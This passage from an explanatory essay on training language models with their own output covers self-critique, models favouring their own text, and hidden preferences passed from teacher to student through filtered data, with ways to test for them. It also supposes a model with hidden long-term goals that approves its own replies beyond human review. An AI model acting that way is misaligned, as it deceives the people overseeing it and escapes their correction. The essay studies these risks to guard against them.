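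The same method can still improve the model overall. If the favourite is correct for 80% of the questions, average accuracy across all questions rises from 56% to 71%, but accuracy on the other 20% falls from 40% to 15%. The average improves even though the model becomes more confident in its mistakes, so it may be the wrong measure if those mistakes concern safety.

The essay accepts that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. Self-critique can work because a model may detect a fault in a finished reply that it didn't avoid while writing. But a model may also favour its own text, as GPT-4 did with its summaries, and training on its choices would strengthen that preference.

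The essay's worst case is a model with hidden long-term goals that acts as its own critic. It could approve replies that serve those goals, and no human reviewer would have a chance to object. The essay gives no evidence that this has happened. It favours methods in which a model writes the criticism and a person makes the final judgement, though these are slower and people also make mistakes.

### What a check has to measure

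Self-training is safer with an outside check, such as the program tests in the last section. A second copy of the same model is a much weaker check because it is likely to make the same mistakes. A different model may catch more of them, unless both models learned the same errors from the same web pages.

An outside check on generated data catches only the problems it tests for. In the owl experiment, the filter kept only replies made up entirely of numbers, but the student still picked up the teacher's preference. Correct programs could pass on an unwanted trait in the same way if the student shares the teacher's starting weights. A developer who suspects this can generate the data with a different base model from the student's, which weakens hidden transfer, or test the student's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the data.

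Such tests need varied questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Nief and colleagues' results suggest varying the system prompt too.

The remedy depends on where the preference comes from. If it comes from users' choices, developers can measure it by comparing the chosen outputs with the rejected ones, and counter it with unselected text. That comparison won't reveal a preference that comes from the teacher, and more data from the same teacher may strengthen it.

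A model fine-tuned on cyborgist sessions could acquire biases from both the writer's selections and the model that wrote the branches. The writer's selections are visible in the tree, but if the model that wrote the branches had been given an unwanted trait, her choices might not remove it. The fine-tuned model would usually start from the same base model, so hidden transfer would be strongest. To check for both kinds of bias, another person could give the model the same unfamiliar openings before and after fine-tuning and compare the unselected continuations without knowing which version wrote them.
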